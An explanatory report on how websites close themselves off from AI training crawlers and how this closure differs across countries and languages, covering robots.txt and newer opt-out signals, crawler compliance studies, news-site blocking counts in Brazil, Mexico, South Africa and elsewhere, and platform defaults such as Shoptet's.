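# Uneven Web Closure Across Languages and Its Effects on Language Models Outside English

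## How web text reaches a language model, and how sites close it off

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn most of what they know from text that programs called crawlers copy from public websites. In 2023 OpenAI announced its own crawler and told site owners how to refuse it, and more and more owners have done so since. *Web closure* means withdrawing pages from AI companies' automatic collection through blocking rules, network blocks, paywalls or exclusive licences. English has so much text online that a model can probably lose a good deal of it and still learn the language and the affairs of the countries that use it. This is less clear for Portuguese, Spanish and smaller languages, and depends on how far closure has gone in each language and how much models need the missing text.

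Owners close their sites largely because an old trade broke down. For decades, search engines copied pages without paying but sent readers back, and owners earned money from those readers. Cloudflare (2025), a company that relays and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, counted how many pages each firm's programs fetched for every visitor the firm sent back. In June 2025 the figure was about 14 for Google, 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. The gap has since narrowed. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, puts the mid-2026 figures near five for Google, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic. Chowdhury adds that Cloudflare sells a remedy for this imbalance and that its count often misses visits from apps.

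### From a news page to a model

An invented newspaper in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, publishes an article about a rise in the city's bus fares. The article takes the usual route to a language model.

A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and downloads what it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl runs one called CCBot and gives away the resulting archive of billions of pages, which is the main public source of training text. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, including OpenAI (GPTBot) and Anthropic (ClaudeBot). All of these are *training crawlers*, which collect pages that someone will later use to train a model.

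The archived copy of the article comes with menus, advertisements and code. People who build a training corpus remove these, run a program that guesses the language, and discard duplicates and pages that look like spam. FineWeb-2, a cleaned collection for languages other than English, was built from Common Crawl this way. The article can be lost at any of these steps for reasons unrelated to its owner's wishes. For example, the program may mistake a short Portuguese text for Galician.

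Software then splits the text into *tokens*, each a word or part of a word, and engineers measure corpora in tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a Portuguese word such as *desenvolvimento* may take several, so the same number of tokens may hold different amounts of writing in two languages.

In *pretraining*, the model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, style and many facts. A single article about bus fares has almost no effect, but a few thousand articles about Recife give the model local knowledge, meaning facts about a place's law, politics, history and daily life that people mostly write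 about in the place's own language. In *post-training*, which follows, the company adjusts the model's behaviour using example answers and ratings of its output. Much of a chatbot's manner, including what it declines to do, comes from this stage.

The article can also reach a reader through a model that never trained on it. When someone in Recife asks ChatGPT what the bus costs now, a *retrieval crawler* named ChatGPT-User downloads the page, and the model then answers from its contents. The industry calls this grounding, which *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) describes as tying a model's output to retrieved source material. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes another kind of crawler, such as OpenAI's OAI-SearchBot, that builds an index for AI search. OpenAI and Anthropic each use separate names for training, search and live fetching, as specification.website's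 *robots.txt for AI crawlers* explains, so an owner can refuse one and admit the others. The owner still has to trust the companies to keep these uses separate, because Liu and colleagues note that an owner cannot verify how a page is used after a search crawler takes it, and that text fetched for an answer could later enter training if a company trains on its chat logs.

### The means of closure

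The commonest means is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The convention dates from 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, codified it in 2022. Three lines are enough to refuse two companies' training crawlers:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. If the Recife newspaper publishes these lines, it asks OpenAI and Common Crawl to collect nothing for training, while ChatGPT-User can still fetch the fares article for a reader and Googlebot can list it in search. An owner can also close single sections, but accented paths on Portuguese or Spanish sites need some care. Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes* that Google recommends writing non-English paths in encoded form, so a rule for `/política/` should read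 `/pol%C3%ADtica/`.

Such a rule affects only future crawls. Copies from earlier crawls stay in the archive unless the owner asks for their removal, as the New York Times and several Danish media organisations have done. Common Crawl plans to comply, according to Tech Policy Press' *Robots.txt Is Having a Moment*. The rule also does not cover copies on other sites. OpenAI acknowledges in *Approach to data and AI* that opt-outs are incomplete because people quote, review and repost text all over the web.

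Google is a special case because Googlebot gathers pages for both search and AI. A site owner who wants to stay in search results but out of training writes a rule for Google-Extended, a name that serves only as a switch and has no crawler of its own. According to Rijo (2026) in *Explaining Google-Extended*, the rule covers the training of Google's Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini apps. It does not affect the AI summaries on Google's search pages, which have a separate control. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* reports that this control has no effect on training.

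Other signals are meant to express more than robots.txt can. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in 2025, add a line such as `Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no`. A third value, `ai-input`, covers live use in answers, and Cloudflare specifies that a missing value expresses no preference. By the time of Windows Central's *Cloudflare updates "robots.txt*, the company had put the signals on more than 3.8 million domains, with training set to "no" until the owner changes it. This is a *platform default*, an opt-out that a hosting company or shop platform writes on its customers' behalf. Most crawlers do not yet read the line, according to specification.website's *Content Signals in robots.txt*. Liu and colleagues found the "noai" tag, which marks a single page as off limits for training, on only 17 of 10,000 leading sites. Open Future's *Divergent Mechanisms Elusive Vocabularies* (2026)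 warns that competing opt-outs with no shared vocabulary invite both over-enforcement and under-enforcement.

Unlike the methods described so far, which only express a site's wishes, network blocking withholds the page. A company such as Cloudflare stands between the site and its visitors, recognises crawlers by their declared names, network addresses or traffic patterns, and responds with an error message, a puzzle meant for humans or decoy text. More than a million Cloudflare customers had switched on its one-click block by July 2025. Chowdhury reports that, for domains that join from 15 September 2026, the company blocks crawlers for training and for AI agents on pages that carry advertising unless the owner objects. A block this broad stops retrieval as well as training, so the Recife reader's question about the bus fare may also go unanswered. Google remains hard to block because Google-Extended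 is not a separate crawler. A network filter can only stop Googlebot, which would remove the site from Google's search results, and few newspapers can do without those.

A paywall keeps out any crawler that cannot log in. Paywalled text can also be removed after it is collected. When GPTBot appeared, OpenAI said it filtered the crawled pages to remove sources behind paywalls, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Launches GPTBot Webcrawler to Train ChatGPT* (2023).

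Licences affect AI companies more unevenly, because a publisher can sell access to one company and refuse the rest. Liu and colleagues saw a small but noticeable number of popular sites lift their restrictions on AI crawlers, probably after such deals. Text under an exclusive licence disappears from Common Crawl, and so from every corpus that outsiders can inspect, but the licensed company still trains its models on it. An audit of public corpora would therefore overstate how much text that company had lost, while measuring its competitors' loss correctly. Newer schemes put the terms in machine-readable form. RSL Standard's *RSL and AI Preferences* describes rules for licensing and payment, and Cloudflare has tested a system that charges crawlers per page.

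### Whether crawlers comply

Robots.txt closes a site only to crawlers whose operators choose to follow it. Liu and colleagues tested compliance on their own websites and got results for eight of the 24 crawler names on their list. Seven crawlers complied, including GPTBot, CCBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User, but ByteDance's Bytespider did not. The other 16 names belonged to crawlers that never visited or to settings like Google-Extended.

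In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied a larger and messier sample of about 3.9 million requests to 36 Duke University websites over some 40 days, from 130 bots that gave a name and many that gave none. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Compliance fell as the rules tightened. Search-optimisation bots complied best, search engines' crawlers were among the worst, and AI assistants and AI data scrapers fell in between. AI search crawlers rarely fetched the file. Some of the violations came from bots using the name of a better-behaved crawler.

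These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Liu and colleagues mostly recorded the declared crawlers of large organisations, while Kim and colleagues recorded any bot that visited. The large declared crawlers matter most for training text, so the three lines above probably do keep the fares article out of Common Crawl's next crawl and OpenAI's own collection. They do little to stop a scraper that uses a false name, or a company that buys text from one. GPTBot presumably runs the same code in Recife as in North Carolina, but this is an inference, since both teams used American sites.

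More recently, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported findings from ScalePost, a firm that tracks more than 50 publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests in 30 days, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low share does not show whether the crawlers followed the rules, because a crawler does not need to reread the file before every page, and 0.15% of a billion is still 1.5 million requests, or up to a thousand per site per day.

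Compliance can also change after a study ends. OpenAI's documentation no longer includes a commitment that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt, according to *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Liu and colleagues' result for that crawler may therefore be out of date, and site owners who want to refuse live fetching may need to block it at the network level.

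### The common opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a shared signal for opting out of AI training, and Anthropic said it had begun building support for it. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had written the specification and submitted it to the IETF that day. The signal is an ordinary robots.txt rule that names a use where it would normally name a crawler (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*).

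```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The companies will phase it in. Microsoft will start on 1 February 2027, and Google aims for early 2027. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* promises support "in the coming months" and says the company's existing controls will stay in force. Anthropic has given no date.

The signal applies to training but not to search or live retrieval, with exceptions that differ by company. Google will treat it as a Google-Extended rule, which also excludes a site from grounding in Gemini, unless the owner has written an explicit Google-Extended rule. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Microsoft offers separate choices for training and grounding. *OpenAI, Google y Microsoft aceptan vetos web al entrenar IA* (Elia, 2026) reminds Spanish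 publishers that the signal does not technically block crawlers or guarantee that text will be removed from models that have already learned from it.

Several gaps in the shared opt-out directly affect languages other than English. Meta has made no commitment, and ByteDance is not among the four companies that have. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents publishers, objected that the four have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or third-party scrapers. A newspaper that publishes the new signal but does not block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, may therefore still find its articles in FineWeb-2. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, points out that no line already in a robots.txt file counts as the shared opt-out, not even a rule addressed to all crawlers. Every owner has to make a new edit, and Alex Springer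 of SPUR, a coalition for publishers' standards, reads the draft as permitting training wherever the owner states no preference. People without technical help often state none. When Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, 59% had never heard of robots.txt.

The draft has no official standing. In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, Cooper (2026) explains that anyone may submit such a document to the IETF, which receives more than a thousand a year, and that two rival drafts are further along. She still thinks four companies of this size could make it the standard in practice. She notes that most of the largest American and European model companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

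### What the evidence has to show

If closure is to change what a chatbot says in Portuguese, four things must hold, and each can fail while the others stand.

Researchers usually test whether closure differs by language by counting robots.txt rules, and the answer depends heavily on the *sampling frame*, the list of sites from which a study draws its sample. Cloudflare found in 2025 that 7.8% of the robots.txt files on leading domains disallowed GPTBot. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports about 38% for the sites IPTC crawls. The lists and dates differ, so a comparison between countries needs the same kind of list in each. The same rate of closure may also affect a language more if it has low *digital language vitality*, meaning that people use it little online and few tools and services support it.

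Closure affects a language model only if it changes the training text. It may not change the text if crawlers ignore the rules, if copies survive elsewhere, or if filters would have discarded the pages anyway. Counting closed sites may also understate the change, since one large newspaper can hold more usable prose than a thousand shop sites.

The changed text must change the model's competence, meaning how well it writes the language and what it knows about the places where people speak it. Models carry over a good deal of what they learn from English, which could make up for missing grammar and general knowledge but is unlikely to supply local facts such as bus fares in Recife.

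Finally, the text must change the values a model expresses, for instance when a user asks about family duties or the police. This step is the hardest to establish, because post-training also shapes such answers and can mask or override the effects of pretraining. It matters for *culturally situated alignment*, which aims to make a model's judgements fit the norms of the community it serves rather than one global average. No study has yet followed a single blocked site through all four steps to a changed answer.

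Researchers also measure these steps in different units, mostly counting blocking by country but sorting corpora by language. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and FineWeb-2 puts articles from Madrid and Mexico City in the same part of the corpus. Portuguese is spoken in Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, among other countries, and Brazil has roughly twenty times as many people as Portugal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brazilian sites supply 90 of every 100 Portuguese tokens and sites in Portugal supply the other 10. If half of Portugal's text disappears, the Portuguese corpus shrinks by only 5%. Researchers studying the language as a whole would barely notice, but a model would lose half its material on Portugal's courts, schools and elections. The same mismatch affects research on values, because opinion surveys sample people by country while a model receives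 questions in a language. A question in Spanish doesn't show whether the answer should follow the norms of Spain or Mexico.

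## Counts of AI-crawler blocking on news sites, by country

Most comparisons between countries count news sites, because news publishers refuse AI crawlers more often than most site owners do and write much of the text that could teach a model about a country's courts, elections and bus fares. Nearly all of these comparisons rely on robots.txt files, so they miss any blocking at the network level.

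### Ten countries at the end of 2023

Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism published an early comparison in 2024. He used the Internet Archive to collect the 2023 robots.txt files of the 15 most widely used online news sources in each of ten countries (the US, the UK, Germany, Spain, Poland, Norway, Denmark, India, Mexico and Brazil). He counted a site as blocking OpenAI if it disallowed GPTBot, ChatGPT-User or all crawlers, and as blocking Google's AI if it disallowed Google-Extended or all crawlers. By the end of 2023, 48% of the sites blocked OpenAI and 24% blocked Google's AI.

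In the US, 79% of the sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 20% in Mexico and Poland. Brazil and Spain fell in between. For Google, the share ranged from 60% in Germany to 7% in Spain and Poland. The sample had 15 sites per country, so each site counts for nearly seven percentage points. Mexico's 20% represents three sites, and Spain's 7% for Google represents one. The US figure is 11 of 14 sites because the archive had no file for the Washington Post. Decisions at one or two sites could account for a gap of 10 or 15 points between two countries, but not for the gap between the US and Mexico.

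A country's result also depends on the kinds of outlet its people read. Across the ten countries, 57% of newspapers and magazines blocked OpenAI, compared with 48% of broadcasters and 31% of online-only outlets. A country whose readers prefer online-only outlets would score lower even if its newspapers blocked as often as American ones. Some of the lists include foreign sites and aggregators such as Yahoo! News, and the Indian list covers only English speakers. Fletcher therefore measured closure in what people in a country read, which is not quite the same as what people there write, and the supply of training text depends on the latter.

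Some of the low figures may also be due to publishers acting late. OpenAI published its blocking instructions in August 2023, and a few leading publishers in most countries used them immediately, but those in Spain, Mexico and Poland acted later. No leading site in Mexico or Poland responded to Google's new crawler name by blocking it, and the few counted as blocking it had already blocked all crawlers for years. The data covered five months, which was too short to tell whether blocking in these countries would later reach the levels seen elsewhere.

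### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Large English-language sites have closed further since then. *Which News Sites Block AI Crawlers in 2025?*, by BuzzStream, which sells software to public-relations firms, covers the 50 most visited news sites in the UK and the 50 most visited in the US, with duplicates removed. It found that 79% of the sites blocked at least one of six training crawlers (81% in the US and 77% in the UK). *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the trade publication Press Gazette had found 61 of 106 leading British and American sites (58%) blocking at least one AI crawler in February 2024.

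The share of sites that block at least one crawler rises as the list of crawlers grows, and no single crawler in BuzzStream's table was blocked by as many as 79% of sites. The sites blocked Common Crawl's CCBot most often (75%), then Anthropic's two training user agents, then GPTBot (62%), and they blocked Google-Extended least often (46%). The CCBot figure matters most for anyone who builds a corpus from Common Crawl. Blocking of Google-Extended also varied among English-language sites, with 58% of the American sites blocking it and only 29% of the British ones. BuzzStream could not explain the difference.

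Nobody has published an equally recent count of leading news sites for Brazil, Mexico or Spain. For Brazil, CommBox's report series *The Protocol Gap* has a broader count that includes small and local outlets as well as famous ones. It reports that 7.2% of the country's news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in November 2025, although 75% had a robots.txt file.

The South African edition appeared in September 2026. According to Davis (2026), in *‘Extraction without compensation’*, its publishers were the International Fund for Public Interest Media, the Journalism Relay Project and a think tank at the Gordon Institute of Business Science. They examined 263 news sites and found that 30.4% blocked at least one AI crawler in May 2026, up from 29.7% in December 2025 and more than four times the Brazilian rate. If the list of sites stayed the same, the increase was two sites.

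Almost the same share of sites had a robots.txt file in South Africa (74.1%) as in Brazil, but about 41% of the South African sites with the file refused an AI crawler, compared with about 10% in Brazil. The difference in blocking therefore comes mainly from what the files contain. Many publishing systems create the file automatically, so having one is weak evidence that anyone at the site has thought about crawlers.

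The South African report also compares types of outlet, but without giving figures for each type. Large, well-funded publishers do most of the blocking. Small, community, independent and vernacular (local-language) outlets make up most of the 263 sites and remain "almost entirely exposed", according to Daily Maverick's *SA news sites block AI scrapers at half the rate*. This is the closest any of these counts comes to comparing languages within one country. The local-language outlets are more open to AI crawlers, but they are also small, and the report does not separate the effect of size from that of language.

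IPTC's count has the widest reach. Its crawler visited 477 publishers in 122 countries on 1 November 2026, according to *Metawatch* (2026). IPTC's robots.txt list is somewhat larger, at about 500 publishers. Of these, 50.9% block none of the 63 AI crawlers that IPTC tracks, and 24.2% block more than 20. Since most publishers either block none or block many, few seem to choose crawlers individually.

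IPTC lists 477 publisher sites by country, but they are spread across 122 countries, and an average of about four sites per country is too few to estimate national blocking rates. A site's listed country also doesn't reliably indicate its language. One of the Brazilian entries is the *Rio Times*, which publishes in English, and several Asian and Middle Eastern entries are the English editions of local outlets.

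For Mexico, the only recent figure comes from a vendor and covers sites of every kind. Atalaya AI's *We checked 751 popular sites in Mexico, the US and Canada* (2026) ranks domains by how many other networks link to them. In October 2026, 20.2% of 243 Mexican sites blocked at least one training crawler, compared with 29.3% of an American sample of .com, .gov and .edu domains and 13.2% of 242 Canadian sites. These figures are weak evidence about news sites, because such lists are full of universities, banks and ministries. The Canadian figure may be the most useful, because Canada publishes mostly in English and its sites blocked crawlers less often than Mexico's.

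### Why a list of leading sites and a census disagree

The British and American figure of 79% and the Brazilian figure of 7.2% are not directly comparable because they come from different sampling frames. The choice of frame can change both the size of the figures and how the countries rank.

In an invented example, two countries have 300 news sites each. In country A, the big publishers are strict about blocking AI crawlers, and almost no other sites block them. In country B, the big publishers are less strict, but slightly more of the smaller sites block crawlers.

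| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking among the 15 largest sites | 12 (80%) | 9 (60%) |
| Blocking among the other 285 | 17 (6%) | 34 (12%) |
| Blocking among all 300 | 29 (9.7%) | 43 (14.3%) |
| Text closed, if the 15 largest write half of it | 43% | 36% |

A researcher who checks only the top 15 news sites in country A reports that 80% are closed to AI crawlers, while one who checks every site reports 9.7%. Both counts are correct, but country A is more closed than country B by the first measure and less closed by the second. For a language model, the share of published text that is closed matters most. Neither researcher has measured this, which requires knowing how much each site publishes.

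At the end of 2023, more than 20% of Brazil's 15 most used news sites blocked OpenAI, according to the Reuters Institute. Two years later, the census found that 7.2% of Brazilian news sites blocked at least one AI crawler. Brazilian publishers are unlikely to have reopened their sites on that scale while publishers elsewhere were closing theirs. The figure is probably lower because the census includes hundreds of small sites that the Reuters Institute list left out. On a list as long as the South African one, 7.2% would be 19 sites, so all 15 of Brazil's most used news sites could be blocking AI crawlers.

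Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), from a company that sells web-scraping tools, points the same way for Brazilian sites in general. It found AI crawlers named in the robots.txt files of 14.3% of 1,111 Brazilian sites. That is twice the census rate for news, although sites that name a crawler do not always block it. Elsewhere, news sites block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found a blocking rate a little under 60% among the top 500 news sites, most of them American or British, and under 10% among the top retailers. Brazilian news sites probably look more open than Brazilian sites in general because the two lists contain sites of very different sizes.

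The same mismatch undermines the main comparison in the Daily Maverick chart, in which South Africa's blocking rate of 30.4% is about half that of leading publishers in the Global North. The gap might be much smaller if South Africa's 15 largest outlets were compared with Germany's. Comparing South Africa with Brazil is fairer, because both editions of *The Protocol Gap* use the same measure and their counts are six months apart. But Brazil has more than three times as many people, and if its list includes a larger share of small-town outlets, that explains part of the fourfold difference between the two countries.

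### Why publishers leave their sites open

According to Davis, the South African report attributes the gap between large and small outlets partly to technical skill and money. A site can refuse crawlers in a few lines. *Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Conteúdos Jornalísticos* (2026), a guide from Brazil's national newspaper association (ANJ) whose second edition urges members to "close the doors", says that a related signal for reserving rights, the TDM Reservation Protocol, is free and needs only a few hours of a developer's time. But a local paper may have no developer, and papers that do write the rules can make mistakes. Tobitt reports that Anthony Katsur of IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, said in January 2026 that publishers' files contain many typos and misconfigurations.

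South Africa's Competition Commission finished an inquiry into digital platforms in November 2025 and required Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and X.AI to train publishers to use opt-outs. This training should increase blocking if publishers allow AI crawlers mainly because they don't know how to opt out. But the country's blocking rate changed by less than a percentage point over the next six months, so either the training had not begun or publishers had other reasons to allow crawlers. The Brazilian count can't show whether ANJ's new guide had an effect, because the guide came out eight months later.

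A publisher short of staff can also end up closed to AI crawlers through its hosting company's settings. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal* lists 21 publishers, out of 502, whose robots.txt files carry Cloudflare's newer signals. Fourteen of them are in Africa, Asia, the Middle East or South America, including in Chad, Suriname and Bolivia. All 14 have Cloudflare's default text, which allows search, disallows training and doesn't mention live answers. None of the 21 is in Brazil, Portugal, Spain or Mexico.

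Many publishers stay open to crawlers because they want readers to find them, which in South Africa mostly means through Google. According to Davis, publishers who want to keep articles out of Google's AI summaries may have to withdraw them from search as well. Google's separate control should now let them avoid this, but a publisher that depends on search traffic still has reason to be wary of changing any Google setting. Such caution would fit the counts, in which British and American publishers block Google-Extended less often than any other training crawler, and all 70 of the large publishers in FT Strategies' *Robots.txt as strategic intent* allow Googlebot at least some access.

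South African publishers have little chatbot traffic to lose by blocking AI crawlers. Between January and May 2025, chatbots sent just under two million visits to 222 of the country's news sites, equal to less than 1% of the 256 million visits South Africans made to the chatbots. Leading news sites lost about a fifth of their daily page views between May 2025 and May 2026, although the report does not attribute the loss to AI.

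Zhao and Berman tried to measure what a block costs. They followed 30 large English-language publishers, 24 of which blocked AI crawlers at some point, and compared each group of blockers with publishers that had not yet blocked. Write Y for the logarithm of a site's weekly visits. For publishers that began blocking in week *g*, the estimated effect in week *t* is

ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_{g−1} | blocking since g] − E[Y_t − Y_{g−1} | not blocking by t]

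The first term is the average change in blockers' traffic since the week before they blocked, and the second is the change in non-blockers' traffic over the same weeks. If blockers lose 9% and non-blockers lose 2%, the estimated effect of blocking is a loss of about seven percentage points. This estimate is valid only if the two groups' traffic would have moved in parallel without the blocks. Their traffic did move in parallel beforehand, and 19 of the 24 blockers changed nothing else in their robots.txt files when they blocked.

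Visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a block, with a 95% interval from roughly 1% to 13%. A panel of American households, which leaves out visits by bots, gave a similar but less certain estimate. After about 20 weeks the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. This explanation is hard to accept in full because visits fell so quickly. Blocking a training crawler does not remove a newspaper from a model that has already learned from it, so only a block on live retrieval could have reduced mentions within six weeks. Chatbots were also sending news sites very little traffic before May 2024, when the study period ends.

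The same study's result for lower-traffic sites is more relevant to a small Brazilian outlet. Among news sites ranked 101st to 500th by traffic, Zhao and Berman estimated that blocking raised traffic by about 2%, with an interval from a 9% loss to a 14% gain. That interval is too wide to rule out a loss, and no one has repeated the study on Portuguese or Spanish sites. Still, no one has shown that blocking reduces traffic for the publishers most likely to stay open. Fear of losing readers may be keeping them open anyway, since they have no studies of their own to check that fear against.

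The hope of payment is a stronger reason to block AI crawlers for large publishers than for small ones. Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the *Telegraph* told BuzzStream that most publishers block because AI companies are unwilling to pay and send almost no readers. Katsur argues that no market for content will form while it is free. A block is also a dated public refusal, and lawyers have cited robots.txt rules in complaints about scraping in Canada, the US and the UK. Blocking therefore helps a publisher that expects to negotiate or sue, but a small publisher that no AI company will approach has little use for a bargaining position and may not bother.

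Germany's *Bild* and France's *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, which *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) attributes to licensing agreements. However, robots.txt files do not always reflect such deals. FT Strategies found in July 2026 that the robots.txt of Spain's *El País* blocks the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search company, even though the newspaper's owner, PRISA Media, has a partnership with Perplexity. Partners may receive articles through a private feed, so a census based on robots.txt would count *El País* as closed to Perplexity even if Perplexity has access to its articles.

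In these counts, sites that chose to stay open look the same as sites that never made a decision. *The Protocol Gap* takes the Brazilian result to mean that many sites do not use robots.txt to express a preference, which seems the safest reading. It fits the size pattern in South Africa and the IPTC finding that half of publishers have no AI rules while a quarter have very long ones. Concern about visibility probably explains more of the reluctance to block Google in particular.

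### Whether Portuguese and Spanish news is more open

News in Portuguese and Spanish is probably more open to AI crawlers than news in English, but the evidence is uneven and is more about countries than languages. The best comparison for Spanish is still from 2023, when three of Mexico's 15 leading sites blocked OpenAI, compared with 11 of 14 in the US. Mexican publishers were only starting to react then, and the one recent Mexican count suggests a smaller difference across sites of all kinds. Spain's leading sites rarely blocked Google in 2023, and there is no newer rate for them. For Portuguese, the evidence is Brazil's blocking rate of 7.2%, compared with 30.4% in South Africa, where much of the press publishes in English. This supports the view that small Brazilian outlets are mostly open, but it doesn't show whether *Folha de S.Paulo* or *O Globo* is more open than the *New York Times*.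 There are no rates for Portugal, Angola or Mozambique.

Language probably doesn't cause the differences in blocking between countries. German publishers blocked Google's AI crawler more often than publishers in any other country in the 2023 count, American publishers block it twice as often as British ones, and Polish publishers blocked crawlers as rarely as Mexican ones. An outlet's size, its dependence on search and its chances of getting a licensing deal explain these differences better, and all three make a small newspaper in Recife less likely to block crawlers.

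## Crawls of whole national webs and the effect of platform defaults

News sites are a small part of any country's web. Shops, clubs, schools, town halls and small firms run most of the rest, and until late 2026 nobody had counted their opt-outs across whole countries. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) did so for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. In October 2026, he visited every domain that Common Crawl had recorded under the five national domain endings, mostly between July and September. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (1.3%) published an opt-out from AI training. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, about 1% in Hungary, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

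These rates are far below those for news sites, and below the 10.6% of the world's million most popular sites that block GPTBot, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. Lawenda defined opt-outs fairly broadly, counting any robots.txt rule that shut a named AI crawler out of the whole site, the line `ai-train=no`, a "noai" tag, a TDM Reservation Protocol file, or a plain-language refusal in one of a few standard files. He left out rules against all crawlers because they do not mention AI, but including them would have raised the range only to 1.19–4.03%.

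The classification seems reliable for the opt-outs it looked for. A language model labelled 300 sites without seeing the program's results, and its labels matched them on 299. A separate check of 100 sites for missed opt-outs found one, but the sample was so small that the program could have missed up to a quarter of all opt-outs. The program could also miss rules addressed to names that are not on its list of AI crawlers. For example, SPIR (2026), a Czech internet industry association, recommends a rule addressed to "MachineLearning", which is not the name of any crawler.

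### Tracing each opt-out to its author

Most site owners don't write their own robots.txt file, because their shop platform, hosting company or publishing software generates one. Lawenda therefore compared the files to work out who had written each opt-out.

Lawenda first checked each file against the templates of five companies. The Czech shop platform Shoptet, the Polish shop platform IdoSell and the German hosting company PixelX apply the opt-out by default, which he called a "vendor default". Cloudflare and the website builder Squarespace offer it as a switch, which he called a "vendor option". If a file matched no template but was byte-for-byte identical to that of another site that opted out, he classed it as a shared file, probably from a plugin or a copied list. He classed all other files as individual.

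Individual files were the largest group in Poland, Hungary and Germany, with 42% to 58% of opt-outs. But this group includes some generated files, because a generator that inserts each site's own address produces a different file every time. In the labelling check, 43% of individual files were marked as generated. When Lawenda ignored addresses, capital letters and blank lines, only 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites had an opt-out file that was still unique. So in each of the five countries, probably fewer than one reachable site in 200 has an opt-out that its owner wrote.

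Opt-outs from AI crawling are far more common when the platform turns them on by default. IdoSell's default block on AI crawlers appears on 95.2% of 2,558 Polish shops. Squarespace's opt-out, which is off by default, is on at 0.19% of its live sites. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt is used by 0.32% to 2.09% of the sites behind its network, depending on the country. Cloudflare writes and updates the file, but according to its documentation customers have to turn the feature on in their security settings, so Lawenda counts it as an option rather than a default.

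### The Shoptet default

Shoptet rents ready-made online shops, mainly to Czech and Slovak merchants. Sedlák's *Miliardový Shoptet posiluje, kupuje teprve rok a půl starou českou AI technologii* reports that about 41,000 shops run on Shoptet and that the Belgian hosting group Team Blue has owned it since 2025. Shoptet's share of Czech online sales is about 40%, according to a sponsored article by Hesová (2026), *Aby AI nevypadala jako AI. Podnikatelé se učí dávat e-shopům „duši“*.

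The company writes the robots.txt file of each shop. Its merchants have three settings, for search, AI answers and AI training, and can set each to "allow", "disallow" or "not set". Shoptet preselects "allow" for search and "disallow" for training and leaves AI answers unset. Its software writes out only the settings that have a value, so a merchant who changes nothing publishes this line:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
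```

Lawenda dated the change using copies in Common Crawl's archive. On 23 of 25 sampled shops, the line was missing between 7 and 18 August 2026 and present between 4 and 17 September, which suggests a single release. On 5 November he opened a trial shop and found the same values already selected.

In October the line was on 60.3% of Shoptet's Czech shops, 62.4% of its Slovak shops and 67.0% of its Hungarian shops. About 1% had a line that allowed every use, and the rest had no line. Lawenda does not explain why. It seems unlikely that more than a third of merchants cleared a new setting within weeks, so the release may not have reached every shop.

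This template produced 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list and 70% on the Slovak list. Without it, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, assuming that none of these shops would have opted out on their own. That assumption is reasonable because few owners opt out when they have to do it themselves. A researcher who had crawled the same Czech sites in July would presumably have found a rate near 0.84% and concluded that Czech owners care about AI training about as little as German owners do.

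The default suits merchants who want chatbots to recommend their products. Brejlová, in *Počet objednávek, které přivedla AI, se v českých e-shopech od ledna zdvojnásobil*, reports on more than a hundred Czech shops studied by Marketing Miner, which sells measurements of visibility in chatbots. Orders from AI assistants doubled between January and July 2026, though they were only 0.6% of orders at the average shop. Maho, another shop platform, explicitly allows AI answers by default while refusing training.

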